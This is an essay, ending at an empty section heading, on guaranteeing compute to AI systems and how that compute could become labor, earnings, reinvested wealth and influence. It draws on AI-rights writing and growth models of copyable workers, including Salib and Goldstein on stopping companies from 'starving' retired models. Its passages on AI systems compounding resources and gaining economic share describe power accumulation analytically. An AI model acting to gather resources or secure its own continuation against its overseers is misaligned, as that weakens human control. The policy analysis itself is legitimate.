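# How Guaranteed Compute for AI Systems Converts into Cognitive Labor, Earnings and Influence

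## What a compute guarantee is and why it might yield more than upkeep

A compute guarantee is an assured supply of computing capacity, with the energy it needs, to an AI system that does not have to earn it. The idea belongs to a small literature on what people might owe AI systems if some of them turn out to matter morally. Much like a basic income or a pension, it gives the recipient enough to keep going whether or not anyone wants to hire it. But an AI system also thinks with compute, so extra compute can increase its output in a way that extra food does not increase a person's. It can mean longer thought, extra copies or more finished work, and some of that may be worth money. The conversion argument is that guaranteed compute can turn into work, money and influence in this way, and then into more compute.

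No known scheme guarantees compute to any AI system. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance*, an essay on law and policy for AI systems that merit moral concern, says this field "does not yet exist". The evidence therefore has to be indirect, from sources such as economic models, laboratory tests and trials in which AI systems handle real money.

### Compute, inference and the GPU-hour

Compute is the computing capacity, including energy, that an AI system runs on. Most of it is in data centers full of GPUs, chips originally designed for graphics that also suit the arithmetic in AI models. heise online's *Anthropic increases Claude usage for AI subscribers through SpaceX cooperation* describes a May 2026 deal in which the AI company Anthropic took over all the capacity of the Colossus data center, which amounted to more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts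 per chip. Customers usually rent compute at a market price per GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of one chip. A site like Colossus can supply about 5.3 million GPU-hours a day.

AI companies use compute for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, often over weeks or months, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and a compute guarantee would mostly pay for this. Inference has become expensive for agents, which are AI systems that work through long tasks on their own and use other software along the way. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that an agent's use of tokens, the word fragments by which providers measure and bill usage, climbs quickly as the agent reasons through a problem. Flat monthly fees then no longer cover providers' costs, so providers turn to metered credits and budgets. A compute guarantee would be a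 promise to cover part of the bill for this metered use.

### Why anyone might owe compute to a machine

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an AI system or an emulation (em for short), which is a working computer model of a particular human brain. Emulations are still hypothetical, but if one existed, its owner could copy it like any other file.

People disagree about whether today's AI systems have minds that matter. Anthropic said in January 2026 that it did not know whether its model Claude has well-being (Fortune, 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs are not conscious, and that a system that believes it is entitled to our care may be impossible to control. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, avoids the dispute by counting systems that look like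 candidates. A candidate needs several, but not all, of these signs: steady goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, learning, and general intelligence. On that definition, Shiller thinks there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

The Center for Reducing Suffering sorts the arguments for AI rights into moral and practical ones. Moral arguments start from moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Most philosophers who look for moral status in machines look for sentience, the capacity to feel. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that an AI that feels nothing could in principle still be a person in the philosopher John Rawls's political sense, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. *Why digital minds could be a big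 deal* argues that we should give a being some consideration even if we cannot tell whether it has moral status.

The practical case does not depend on what AIs feel. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because regular trade would give both humans and AIs a reason to keep the peace.

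None of this deals with compute directly. The survey *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes close, with a questionnaire that covers "computing rights" such as updates, maintenance, access to energy and self-development. Salib and Goldstein also show, in passing, why someone might ask for compute in particular. If the law forbids a company to delete an old model, the company can still "starve" it by giving nearly all its computers to the successor. A compute guarantee would prevent this.

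*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is the fullest treatment of what digital minds could claim. It expects them to be cheap to maintain, because hardware should come to cost much less than a human brain and body, and a digital mind needs no housing, transport or medicine. In its hypothetical example, the energy one person needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That energy would support 120 months of digital life or one month of human life, which in a shortage would be a strong case for giving it to the digital minds. A critique written for Arb Research, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the claim of cheap upkeep has little support beyond the falling price of hardware.

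Digital minds can also multiply as fast as someone supplies hardware, so population growth that takes humans centuries might take them a fraction of a human lifetime. Shulman and Bostrom apply this to a universal basic income. If every copy has as strong a claim as a human, the money soon runs out. An equal payment falls below what a human can live on, toward the running cost of a digital mind. Aiming for equal benefit instead doesn't help humans, since the sum that buys a person one more day might buy a digital mind a year. They call the resulting claims "effectively insatiable". The Arb Research critic replies that a state may pay more to those who need more, as it does with disability benefits, and that few people call this discrimination. That seems right about how to divide a budget between humans and machines, but it doesn't stop the number of claimants from growing. To limit that growth,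 Shulman and Bostrom consider requiring a bond that covers a copy's needs before anyone may create it, or permits under a quota. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman 2023), their later paper, treats such rules as a condition of having any universal safety net.

By a rough calculation, guaranteeing 300 million digital minds one GPU-hour a day each would take 12.5 million chips running around the clock, or about 57 sites the size of Colossus. Shiller doubts that compute will be the main limit on how many digital minds there are, but that forecast is about minds somebody wants to run, and a guarantee would also cover those nobody wants to run. The number of claimants is also unclear, since one model on one cluster of chips might play a hundred different virtual friends.

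### What counts as upkeep

Unlike an animal without food, a trained model can survive without being run, as a stored file. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing enough of the most advanced systems to rebuild them later, and suggest that spending around 0.1% of the running budget on this would be reasonable. A storage guarantee would therefore be enough for bare survival, and it would cost little. In a compute guarantee, upkeep has to mean the compute a system needs to keep running at an agreed speed. Somebody has to choose that speed, since no biological need sets it, and any compute the guarantee supplies beyond upkeep is surplus compute.

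Even a compute grant that covers only upkeep gives a digital mind time to work, unless the terms keep it from taking on outside tasks. A person on a basic income receives money for food and already has waking hours, whereas a digital mind gets its waking hours from the grant itself.

Surplus compute can also let an AI system think faster. Shulman and Bostrom expect roughly proportional gains at first, with twice the hardware giving about twice the thinking in a day, until speeds approach the technical limit. Present-day models may behave differently, and tests can determine whether they do.

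### The five premises

Written out, the conversion argument needs all of these:

1. A system can put the compute that keeps it running to other tasks. The evidence is in controlled tests, where researchers give a model more compute and measure how much more, or better, work comes out.
2. Somebody will buy the output. Economic models of copyable workers bear on this, and so do live trials in which AI systems run shops or pay their own costs.
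3. The holder can keep the proceeds. That depends on law, and on the record of other owners that are not mortal people.
4. The proceeds buy more compute, or other people's cooperation. Rental prices are evidence on the compute, persuasion experiments on the cooperation.
5. The holder reinvests more of its income than other owners do. Here the evidence is growth theory and the history of funds that outlive their founders.

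A little algebra shows how these fit together. Say the guarantee supplies *G* GPU-hours a year and upkeep takes *U* of them. Each surplus hour earns *v* dollars, the holder keeps a fraction *k* of that and reinvests a fraction *s* of what it keeps, and a GPU-hour rents for *p* dollars. The extra compute from one round is then

(*G* − *U*) × *v* × *k* × *s* / *p*.

In an invented example, a holder with 10,000 guaranteed hours uses 6,000 for upkeep and has 4,000 left. At $3 an hour, those earn $12,000. If the holder keeps all of it and reinvests half, the $6,000 buys 3,000 more hours at a rental price of $2 an hour. (If the system may also work during its upkeep hours, *G* replaces *G* − *U* and the result is two and a half times as large.) Because the terms are multiplied, the process stops if any of them is zero.

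Two of the terms look weak. One is *v*/*p*, what an hour of machine work earns divided by what it costs. Shulman and Bostrom describe a world in which people keep making digital minds and hardware until wages barely cover the cost of running another mind. Then *v* falls to about *p*, and working earns no more than renting out the chips.

The other is *k*. Salib and Goldstein write that under present law, an AI cannot make an enforceable contract, and its owner may take whatever it earns. Contract rights would be mostly useless to it without property rights, because the owner could still take the earnings. A human or a company might hold the money on the system's behalf, but that arrangement depends on how firmly the law binds the holder.

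Salib and Goldstein picture an AI with those rights that designs a vaccine for people who own computers, takes compute as payment, and then makes another such deal. That AI has to bargain for its first unit of compute, which a compute guarantee would supply free. A system with the guarantee could also turn down bad offers, because it would keep running without them.

### Running time, credits or hardware

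How much of this is possible depends on what the grantor provides. The narrowest form is running time for one named system. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) describes something similar. When a company asks an AI whether it consents to work, the alternative matters, and a generous one is "retirement", in which the company keeps running the system in pleasant circumstances, perhaps slowly to save compute. A retired system can think and, if it is connected to the outside world, write, advise, trade and try to persuade people. It cannot sell its hours or pass them to a better model, which could limit it severely. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace "obsolete" minds with newer ones that produce more on the same chips, so a retired system would compete with its own successors, possibly at reduced speed.

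The closest existing practice to a compute guarantee is Anthropic's treatment of Claude Opus 3 in February 2026, after the model had been retired from regular service. Suleyman, who disapproves, recounts that the company interviewed the model about its preferences and gave it a blog because it had said it would like to keep sharing its reflections. Writing posts takes some inference, but Suleyman does not describe any promise of a set amount of compute.

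Transferable credits allow far more. The holder can use them to run faster, start copies, or hire a newer model to do the work. It can also sell them, so even a system with no marketable skill would collect the rental price of the compute. The guarantee is then a form of income, and the argument no longer depends on the system doing useful work or finding buyers for it. The unit of the credit also matters a good deal, because when rental prices fall, a credit in GPU-hours loses resale value, while a credit in dollars buys more hours.

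Forethought proposes a similar payment, in which AI companies would promise to rebuild old models one day and give them resources, up to a fair maximum, for whatever long-term goals they had. It expects the promise to cost little if developers give their systems the intended goals, since such a system would return the payment or spend it in ways the developers approve of. On that reasoning, conversion matters mostly for systems with goals their developers did not intend.

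The broadest form of guarantee is owned hardware with its own energy supply. The owner can lease it out or borrow against it, and it keeps working if the grantor changes their mind. But it ages, and it needs a building, cooling, repairs and someone to hold legal title. Property rights for AIs would not automatically lead to AIs owning hardware. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview about one such proposal, Assadi says that humans could go on owning land and the companies that supply compute. AIs might then have money but still rent their compute.

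### More compute, a larger share, more influence

A holder's compute can grow while its share of the world's compute shrinks. Suppose it starts with 1,000 chips out of a million, or 0.1%. Some years later it has 2,000, but the world has three million, so its share has fallen to 0.07%. The first four premises are enough to support the absolute gain. The premise about reinvestment is needed to explain how the holder's share could grow too, though a holder that earned a better return than others could also increase its share without saving more.

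Which of the two measures matters depends on what one is worried about. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might do very well on 0.01% of all resources, perhaps 90% as well as if they had everything, provided digital minds had made the total large enough. That is reassuring about living standards, but much less so about whether humans would keep winning votes or auctions, where the outcome depends on who has more.

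Earning power and influence don't always go together either. A system that quietly resells GPU-hours may earn a lot without changing anyone's mind, while one that writes a popular free blog may influence many people and earn little. If each copy of a system gets a vote, having many copies can bring power without any money changing hands. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest that whoever makes duplicates might have to share a single vote with them. Bostrom and Shulman look to campaign finance law, which can limit what billionaires and corporations do with their money, as a model for adapting the free-speech rights of AIs with superhuman abilities.

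## Economic models of copyable workers and what their labor earns

A copyable worker is one whose skills an employer can duplicate for the cost of the hardware that runs the copy. AI systems are copyable workers, and ems would be too. Human wages hold up partly because it takes so long to produce another skilled person. A new lawyer, for example, takes some 25 years and a lot of schooling. If a new lawyer required only a file transfer and a rented chip, pay for legal work should fall until it barely covered the chip's rent. In the conversion formula, *v* would then fall to about *p*. Economists have modeled this case formally, and their models make it possible to put a price on a compute guarantee.

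### Hanson's growth model

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, takes a standard model of economic growth and adds machines that can replace people. The production function is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here *Y* is the economy's output per year, *A* the general level of technology, *L* labor, *M* ordinary computers, and *K* every other kind of capital, including factories, roads and education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input, so with α at 0.25, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%.

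Hanson adds machine workers to the model by writing labor as L = H + U, where *H* is human labor and *U* is the labor of machines intelligent enough to do a human's job. (This *U* is unrelated to the upkeep hours in the conversion formula.) Machine workers compete with people because they add to the supply of labor, whereas ordinary computers multiply labor by making each worker more productive.

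The next step is to find what a computer has to earn. Say it costs *P*, and investors want an interest rate of *I* on their money. Whoever buys the computer needs to recover the interest and also the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Hanson writes the growth rate of the computer price as ln′P, which is negative when prices fall, and the extra yearly output from one more computer as Y_M. Then

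Y_M = (I − ln′P) × P

Suppose a computer costs $30,000, interest is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous decline of 34.7% a year. The computer has to earn about $11,900 a year, of which more than $10,000 just offsets its loss in value. Investors would buy more computers if they earned more than this, until the return came down, and would wait for lower prices if they earned less. An owner who leased the computer out would have to charge the same amount, so Y_M is in effect its rental price.

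In a competitive market the wage is Y_L, the output that one more worker adds. While computers are expensive, a machine worker would cost more than a human one, so nobody builds any, and wages rise with output per person. Once the price of computers, *P*, has fallen far enough, investors start building machine workers on the same hardware as ordinary computers. If machine workers earned more than ordinary computers, investors would build only machine workers, and the extra labor would pull the wage down. The wage must therefore equal Y_M, the output that one more computer adds. From then on, human and machine workers alike earn the rental price of a computer. The wage is the same whether investors own the machine workers or lend to free ones who repay the loan from their pay.

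Hanson's numerical example sets α at .25, β at .5 and γ at .02. The human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. In steady growth, the growth rate of output is

(technology growth + *a* × population growth + *c* × rate of computer price decline) / (1 − β − *c*)

Before machine workers exist, *a* is α and *c* is γ. Afterward, *a* is zero and *c* is α + γ, because the labor supply then grows with the supply of computers rather than the number of people.

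| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, weight on population growth | .25 | 0 |
| *c*, weight on falling computer prices | .02 | .27 |
| Growth of output | .0207 / .48 = 4.3% a year | .1036 / .23 = 45% a year |
| Output doubles in | 16 years | 18 months |
| Wages | rise 2.8% a year | halve every two years |

Wages can halve every two years while output doubles every 18 months because the number of workers grows even faster than output. On these figures, it grows at about 80% a year, so output per worker falls.

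The growth rates depend heavily on the inputs. Raising the exponents by 20% shortens the doubling time to less than six months, and Hanson also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready for work at once. The wage result is more robust because it needs only free entry, meaning that anyone can build another machine worker when machine workers earn more than their hardware costs. It also holds in a more realistic version where computers take over one type of job after another. People keep the jobs in which they have the biggest advantage, and their wages rise for a long time. Wages fall only after computers do most of the work, and only if the human advantage is limited in size.

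### The em economy

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) describes how wages might fall if the machine workers were ems, which would have human preferences and could turn a job down. Suppose someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind either way about having copies of herself around. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which for her means that its wages, plus interest on any money it started with, would cover some minimum standard of living. When wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even start with a loan for its hardware and pay it off by working. She therefore keeps agreeing to copies until the wage falls to her minimum.

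Most ems might refuse such offers, but that makes little difference as long as a few accept and there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. The pay for contract law then ends up near the lowest that any capable em lawyer will take, and copies of that lawyer make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers. Lenders speed this up by looking for ems who will work hard for little pay. A copy whose plans fail can run out of money, and then the owner of the hardware evicts it.

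Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time ems from 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks the wage into hardware costs, the cost of training an em for the job divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training costs $1 million and must be recovered in a year of nonstop work, a single worker must charge an extra $114 an hour, while each of 1,000 copies must charge only an extra 11 cents.

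Hanson calls the copies of one original a clan. The 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. A clan can also invest and negotiate for its members. Short-lived copies do most of the work, each finishing one task and then ending or retiring. An em who works eight hours and rests for 16 needs hardware all day, so a copy that works eight hours and stops costs a third as much per working hour.

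Retirement is cheap because an em can run slowly. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to be proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. Suppose an em at human speed costs $24,000 a year. At a thousandth of that speed it would cost $24 a year, and a fund of $480 earning 5% would pay for it indefinitely. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* adds that a slowed em still needs about as much memory, so past some point slowing it further saves very little money. The fund could fail if interest rates fell or the civilization around it collapsed.

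An em with savings can live without working, but the typical em has to work to keep its hardware. Whether an em has savings depends partly on how freely it copies itself. In *Racing Toward The Spike*, Hanson says that an em that limits its copying "might turn an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth", even though the typical copy would have a near-subsistence income.

Humans in this world are in much the same position as the ems with savings. A post on the economics site Econlib restates the conclusion its author shares with Hanson: wages fall to subsistence for people and robots alike, but people consume far more than that because they own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Hanson has tried to reassure readers by noting that near-subsistence wages were normal for almost all humans until a few hundred years ago. Econlib (2016) replies that no middle-class parent would feel better if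 told this about their own child.

Hanson's picture of the em economy is a long chain of guesses, as he acknowledges. Slate Star Codex quotes his estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. Most of the detail is unnecessary for the argument that compute converts into labor and earnings, which depends on copying being cheap and on enough workers, or their owners, accepting a wage close to the cost of hardware.

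### What a grant is worth when wages equal hardware costs

None of these works estimates the value of a compute guarantee, but it is easy to infer from them. If the wage equals the rent on the hardware, an em without a grant spends its whole wage on rent and saves nothing. An em with a grant earns the same wage for the same work but pays no rent, so it keeps the whole wage. The grant is therefore worth the hardware's rent, which the holder can earn either by working on the hardware or by leasing it to someone else.

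EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two current prices for renting the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Completed rentals averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October on an index that gives more weight to larger deals, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The lower figure is the better guide for a seller because it reflects what customers paid.

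A grant of eight such GPUs for a year would provide 70,080 GPU-hours, worth about $192,000. If the system's upkeep takes one GPU, that uses 8,760 hours, worth $24,000, and leaves 61,320 hours, worth $168,000. The holder could lease out the other seven GPUs for that amount, or use them to run seven copies of itself that work for clients. At a wage of $2.74 an hour, the copies would earn the same $168,000, which the original would in effect collect as rent. If the original also worked during its upkeep hours, it would collect the full $192,000.

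In this model, banning resale does very little to stop a compute grant from turning into income. A client pays $2.74 for an hour of em labor whether it rents a chip and runs an em on it or hires the grant holder, so a holder that works for clients is selling its compute as finished work. To prevent this, the grantor would also have to forbid outside work and check that the system wasn't doing any.

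A free GPU is worth its rental price to a system that could have rented one anyway, even when wages are higher than hardware costs. At the top of Hanson's range, wages are four times the rent, so an em without a grant could rent a GPU for $24,000 a year, earn $96,000 with it and keep $72,000. A free GPU only saves that em the $24,000. But a system that nobody will rent to, perhaps because it cannot sign an enforceable contract, would otherwise earn nothing, so the free GPU is worth the full $96,000 to it. According to Salib and Goldstein, present law puts today's AI systems in this group but also lets their owners take the money.

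Hanson notes that low wages remove most of the profit from owning ems as slaves, because an owner who takes an em's wage also has to pay for its hardware. A compute guarantee restores that profit, because the owner can keep the entire wage if someone else pays for the hardware. A guarantee for a system with no right to property is therefore a subsidy for its owner.

Even a holder that keeps its money can get only so far by work alone. When *v* equals *p*, they cancel out of the conversion formula, and each surplus hour buys at most one hour in return. If the holder sells 61,320 hours this year and buys 61,320 next year at the same price, it has only postponed using its compute. To get ahead, it must invest the money in assets that pay a return, such as chips or stocks, and whether its share of the economy then grows is a question about saving.

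A market for surplus compute already exists. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI companies that seem to have committed to more servers than they can use. Rental prices are unsteady. The index of completed rentals fell 1.8% in the week before EconoTimes published its figures, but was still 4.6% higher than a month earlier. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply. In the example, each 10% drop in the rental price cuts the surplus's yearly value by about $17,000.

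### Skills that somebody owns

In the basic model, anyone can copy a skilled worker. If only one party can make copies, that party can restrict their number and charge more. Hanson expects some families of copies to do this by deciding centrally how many copies to make. They would charge well above the cost of one more copy for their labor, as software companies do for their products, to recover what they spent on training.

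The company that owns an AI model normally controls who can copy it. The company can charge for each use, in which case a grant holder that hires its newest model pays for the model as well as the chips. The model's owner collects the premium for scarce skill, and the supplier of compute still gets only the rental price. The grant holder would collect the premium only if it had both a valuable skill that others couldn't copy and the right to sell that skill.

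Competition can shrink the premium. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell steeply during 2026 while GPU rents rose. Phillips attributes the drop to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and thinks sustained profits are unlikely any time soon. This suggests that owning a good model doesn't guarantee a large markup, though token prices don't measure *v*/*p* directly. A GPU can produce more tokens per hour as software improves, so revenue per GPU-hour could hold steady or even rise as the price of each token falls. With a good open model, neither a grant holder nor its competitors would owe a license fee, so the grant holder's pay would again fall to about the rent.

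### Jobs reserved for people

People may want a human for some services even if a machine could do the job as well. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, treats this "relational sector" as one way human employment could survive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do all the work people do.) Wages currently make up about 60% of all income, and Imas and Trammell ask which kinds of scarcity would keep that share up and which would let it collapse.

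Hanson also models an economy in which some work remains human-only. If that work keeps a weight of .05 in the production function, where all human labor used to have .25, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with output at nearly 30% a year. Machine workers can't take these jobs, so they still earn the falling rental price of a computer. Human-only jobs could make people much richer without raising *v* for an AI system with a compute grant. They could even reduce the system's influence, since the human services it might want to buy would keep getting more expensive relative to its compute.

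Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is less sure that a preference for people protects their wages for long. In his model, enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if they could have an AI that matched the best in the world, knew them perfectly and was available at any hour. If such a system needs so much compute that it isn't worth running, people keep the job, but the cost of running the system still limits what they can charge.

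### How a price on compute caps wages

Restrepo defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of compute. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as the arts or hospitality, which need not. As compute grows, AI systems eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, because leaving any kind entirely to a fixed number of people would hold back the rest of the economy. People may still do some of this work alongside them.

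Once that has happened, the economy can produce more simply by adding compute, and a worker is worth the compute she saves. Suppose replacing an hour of a translator's work takes ten GPU-hours, at $2.74 per GPU-hour. Nobody would then pay the translator more than $27.40 an hour. If a better algorithm needed only one GPU-hour, the most she could charge would drop to $2.74. Supplementary work that nobody has automated pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise employers would switch to AI.

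Human wages stay positive in this model, and their total is higher than before AGI. Restrepo shows this by imagining that some workers form a zone without AGI and carry on as before. They would produce at least their old wages there, so the competitive economy outside has to pay them at least that much as a group. But wages stop growing with the economy, and labor's share of income falls toward zero.

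Compute might take a while to match human brainpower, even if AGI already existed. Restrepo puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21, a figure from a 2023 estimate. At the low end, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10^25, so compute would have to grow roughly 80,000-fold to match them on this measure. Restrepo's long-run ceiling for compute, 10^54, is far above that level.

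### Land, energy and other scarce inputs

*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI, is more pessimistic about wages because it allows for inputs that investment cannot expand. Barnett starts from a simpler production function with labor and capital, Y = A × L^a × K^b, in which the wage is proportional to L^(a−1) × K^b. With made-up exponents of .6 for labor and .3 for capital, a tenfold increase in labor alone cuts the wage to 40% of its original level, and a tenfold increase in both cuts it to 79%. The exponents sum to .9, and the remaining .1 represents land or some other input in fixed supply.

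Better technology can keep wages from falling as the number of workers grows, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and AGI might speed up progress enough to raise wages for many years. Barnett argues that such progress can't continue forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When progress slows, the growing number of workers pushes wages toward the least that any worker can live on. That could be less than a person needs, since an AI system may use much less energy. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity.

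A common reply is based on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything. Barnett accepts the principle but points out that it doesn't determine how large the gain is, so the wage from the best available trade could still be too low to buy food.

Restrepo and Barnett differ mainly over inputs other than compute and human skill, such as land and electricity. Restrepo argues that total wages stay above their old level, but he acknowledges that his argument requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If workers in the zone without AGI had to compete with data centers for land and electricity, they might not be able to produce what they used to. Restrepo thinks the harm would be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. That seems reasonable for the next few decades, but Barnett's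 argument is about the period after the easy expansion ends.

The same disagreement affects how well a compute guarantee would keep its value. In Hanson's model, other capital doesn't get cheaper the way computers do, so output grows more slowly than the number of computers, and each computer adds less and less to output. The 61,320 surplus hours in the example would earn $168,000 at first, $84,000 after two years and about $5,300 after ten. They could still run as many copies, but their earnings would buy much less land or human help. In Restrepo's model, compute can do all the bottleneck work, including physical work, and the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant level. A fixed grant would then keep its buying power, even as it became a tiny fraction of the world's compute.

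If energy turns out to be the scarce input, it matters that the guarantee covers energy as well as chips. A grant of hardware alone could leave a system with machines it can't afford to power. A grant that includes energy would protect the system from the fall in wages that Barnett describes, and would be worth more if the price of electricity rose.

### How today's AI systems differ from ems

Hanson expected ems to arrive before AI that could match people in most areas. In the io9 interview, he estimated that such AI would take two to four centuries, based on what older AI researchers told him about their own fields. Ems still don't exist, and AI systems are already doing paid work. The growth model still applies, because it covers any machine that can take over a human job, but several features of the em economy don't apply to AI systems.

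Ems have a lowest acceptable wage because they are copies of people, who care about how they live. An AI model normally works on whatever its operator assigns. The operator will run another copy whenever the revenue covers the cost, so wages can fall without selection first favoring workers who accept low pay. AI systems also need no time off. An agent session that starts, completes a task and stops is already much like one of Hanson's short-lived copies. Both differences suggest that AI wages would fall to hardware costs sooner than em wages would.

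Those hardware costs are harder to estimate. The example gave one system one GPU, which suits an em that occupies its own hardware. A large AI model may need many chips to load, but can then serve many users at once. The cost of one more conversation is low when the chips are already running, and high when a cluster has to run for that conversation alone. A retired model with few users might therefore have much higher upkeep per task than a popular one.

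For a guarantee, the most important difference between ems and AI models is how fast they go out of date. Hanson gives ems a working life of up to a few centuries of experience before younger ones outcompete them, while an AI model can have a better successor within months. Hanson's 1994 essay specifies that wages are per unit of output, not per hour worked, so competition sets pay by what the best available worker needs to do the job. If a new model gets three times as much done with each GPU-hour, an older one earns only a third of the rental price. In the example, its surplus compute would earn $56,000 a year from work, compared with $168,000 from leasing out the chips. A ban on resale therefore does reduce an outdated system's income, unless the system can run the newer model on its own hardware.

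## Economic models of saving, reinvestment and selection

A holder can raise its share of the economy by investing its earnings, but only if it leaves enough of the return invested. Economists have mostly studied this process to explain why some families get richer than others. A few have also studied what happens when machines do the work, or when the machines themselves save and multiply.

### When reinvestment raises a holder's share

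Say a holder's capital earns a return of *r* a year. If the holder reinvests a fraction *s* of that income and spends the rest, its capital grows at *s* × *r*. Meanwhile, the total wealth of the economy grows at *g*. The holder's share of the total grows at the difference between these rates, so after *t* years

share(t) = share(0) × exp((*s* × *r* − *g*) × *t*)

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

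Suppose *r* is 20% and *g* is 15%, as might happen in an economy that AI has sped up a great deal. A holder who reinvests everything then gains 5% a year on the rest of the economy. Its share doubles in ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 years. Going from one millionth of the economy to 1% is a 10,000-fold increase, which takes ln 10,000 / 0.05, or about 184 years. Holders who spend some of their income do much worse:

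| Fraction reinvested | Yearly change in share | Share after 50 years, starting from one millionth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +5% | 12 millionths |
| 90% | +3% | 4.5 millionths |
| 75% | 0 | 1 millionth |
| 50% | −5% | 0.08 millionths |
| 0% | −15% | 0.0006 millionths |

The break-even saving rate is *g*/*r*, here 75%. If everyone earns the same return and all income comes from capital, *g* is simply the average saving rate times *r*, so the holder has to save more than the average owner does. A higher return than other owners get would also work. A tax that only this holder paid would have the opposite effect, and at 25% of its returns would stop its share from growing at all. (The equation treats *g* as given, which is fine for a small holder. A holder that owned half the economy would raise *g* by its own saving.)

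Selection can favor savers even if hardly any holders want to save. In a group of 1,000 holders with equal starting wealth, 999 might reinvest half their income and one might reinvest all of it. At a 20% return, compounded continuously, that one holder's wealth grows at 20% a year and the others' at 10%. After about 69 years, it owns as much as the other 999 combined.

### What a guarantee does to saving and returns

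A compute guarantee raises *s* because the holder no longer has to pay for its own upkeep. In the earlier example of an eight-GPU grant, upkeep was about $24,000 a year. Without a guarantee, a holder with $120,000 invested at 20% would spend its whole income on upkeep. A holder with $480,000 would earn $96,000 and could reinvest 75% of it, just enough to hold its share. If a guarantee covers the upkeep, a holder with any amount of capital can reinvest everything. The guarantee therefore matters most to small holders and hardly at all to a system that is already rich.

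The holder may not want to reinvest its income. A retired system that cares about writing or thinking might spend it all on running faster, which is consumption in the equation, like a person's spending on a holiday.

Unlike covered upkeep, surplus compute adds money without changing the rate at which money grows. The surplus in the same example was worth $168,000 a year. A holder that invested all of it at 20% would, after a few decades, be about as rich as if it had started with a lump sum of $840,000. If the rental price halved every two years, as in Hanson's growth model, the equivalent lump sum would be about $307,000.

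Investing in chips is riskier than their rent alone suggests, because *r* is the return after losses in value. A chip that earns 50% of its price in rent each year, after power and other running costs, and loses 30% of its value returns 20%. If it lost 40%, it would return 10%, and even a holder who reinvested everything would fall behind an economy growing at 15%. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a 2020 study that found GPUs losing 30% of their value a year, compared with an old rule of thumb of 5–10% for capital in general.

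Investors disagree about whether chips still lose value that fast. Fortune (2025) reports investor Michael Burry's estimate that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and the research firm Alpine Macro's reply that such fears are overstated. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) is closer to Burry's view. It argues that resale prices don't support a useful life of five or six years, partly because buyers need power, cooling and expertise, and most companies with these are also potential sellers. Rental prices for Nvidia's older chips rose in 2026, but Digital Citizen cautions that short-term shortages can also raise prices. A 30% loss seems a reasonable planning figure to me only because nobody has a much better one.

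If the guarantee keeps supplying compute, the holder doesn't need to buy chips. It can avoid the problem by putting its earnings into stocks or land, which don't go out of date in the same way.

### Fixed and growing grants

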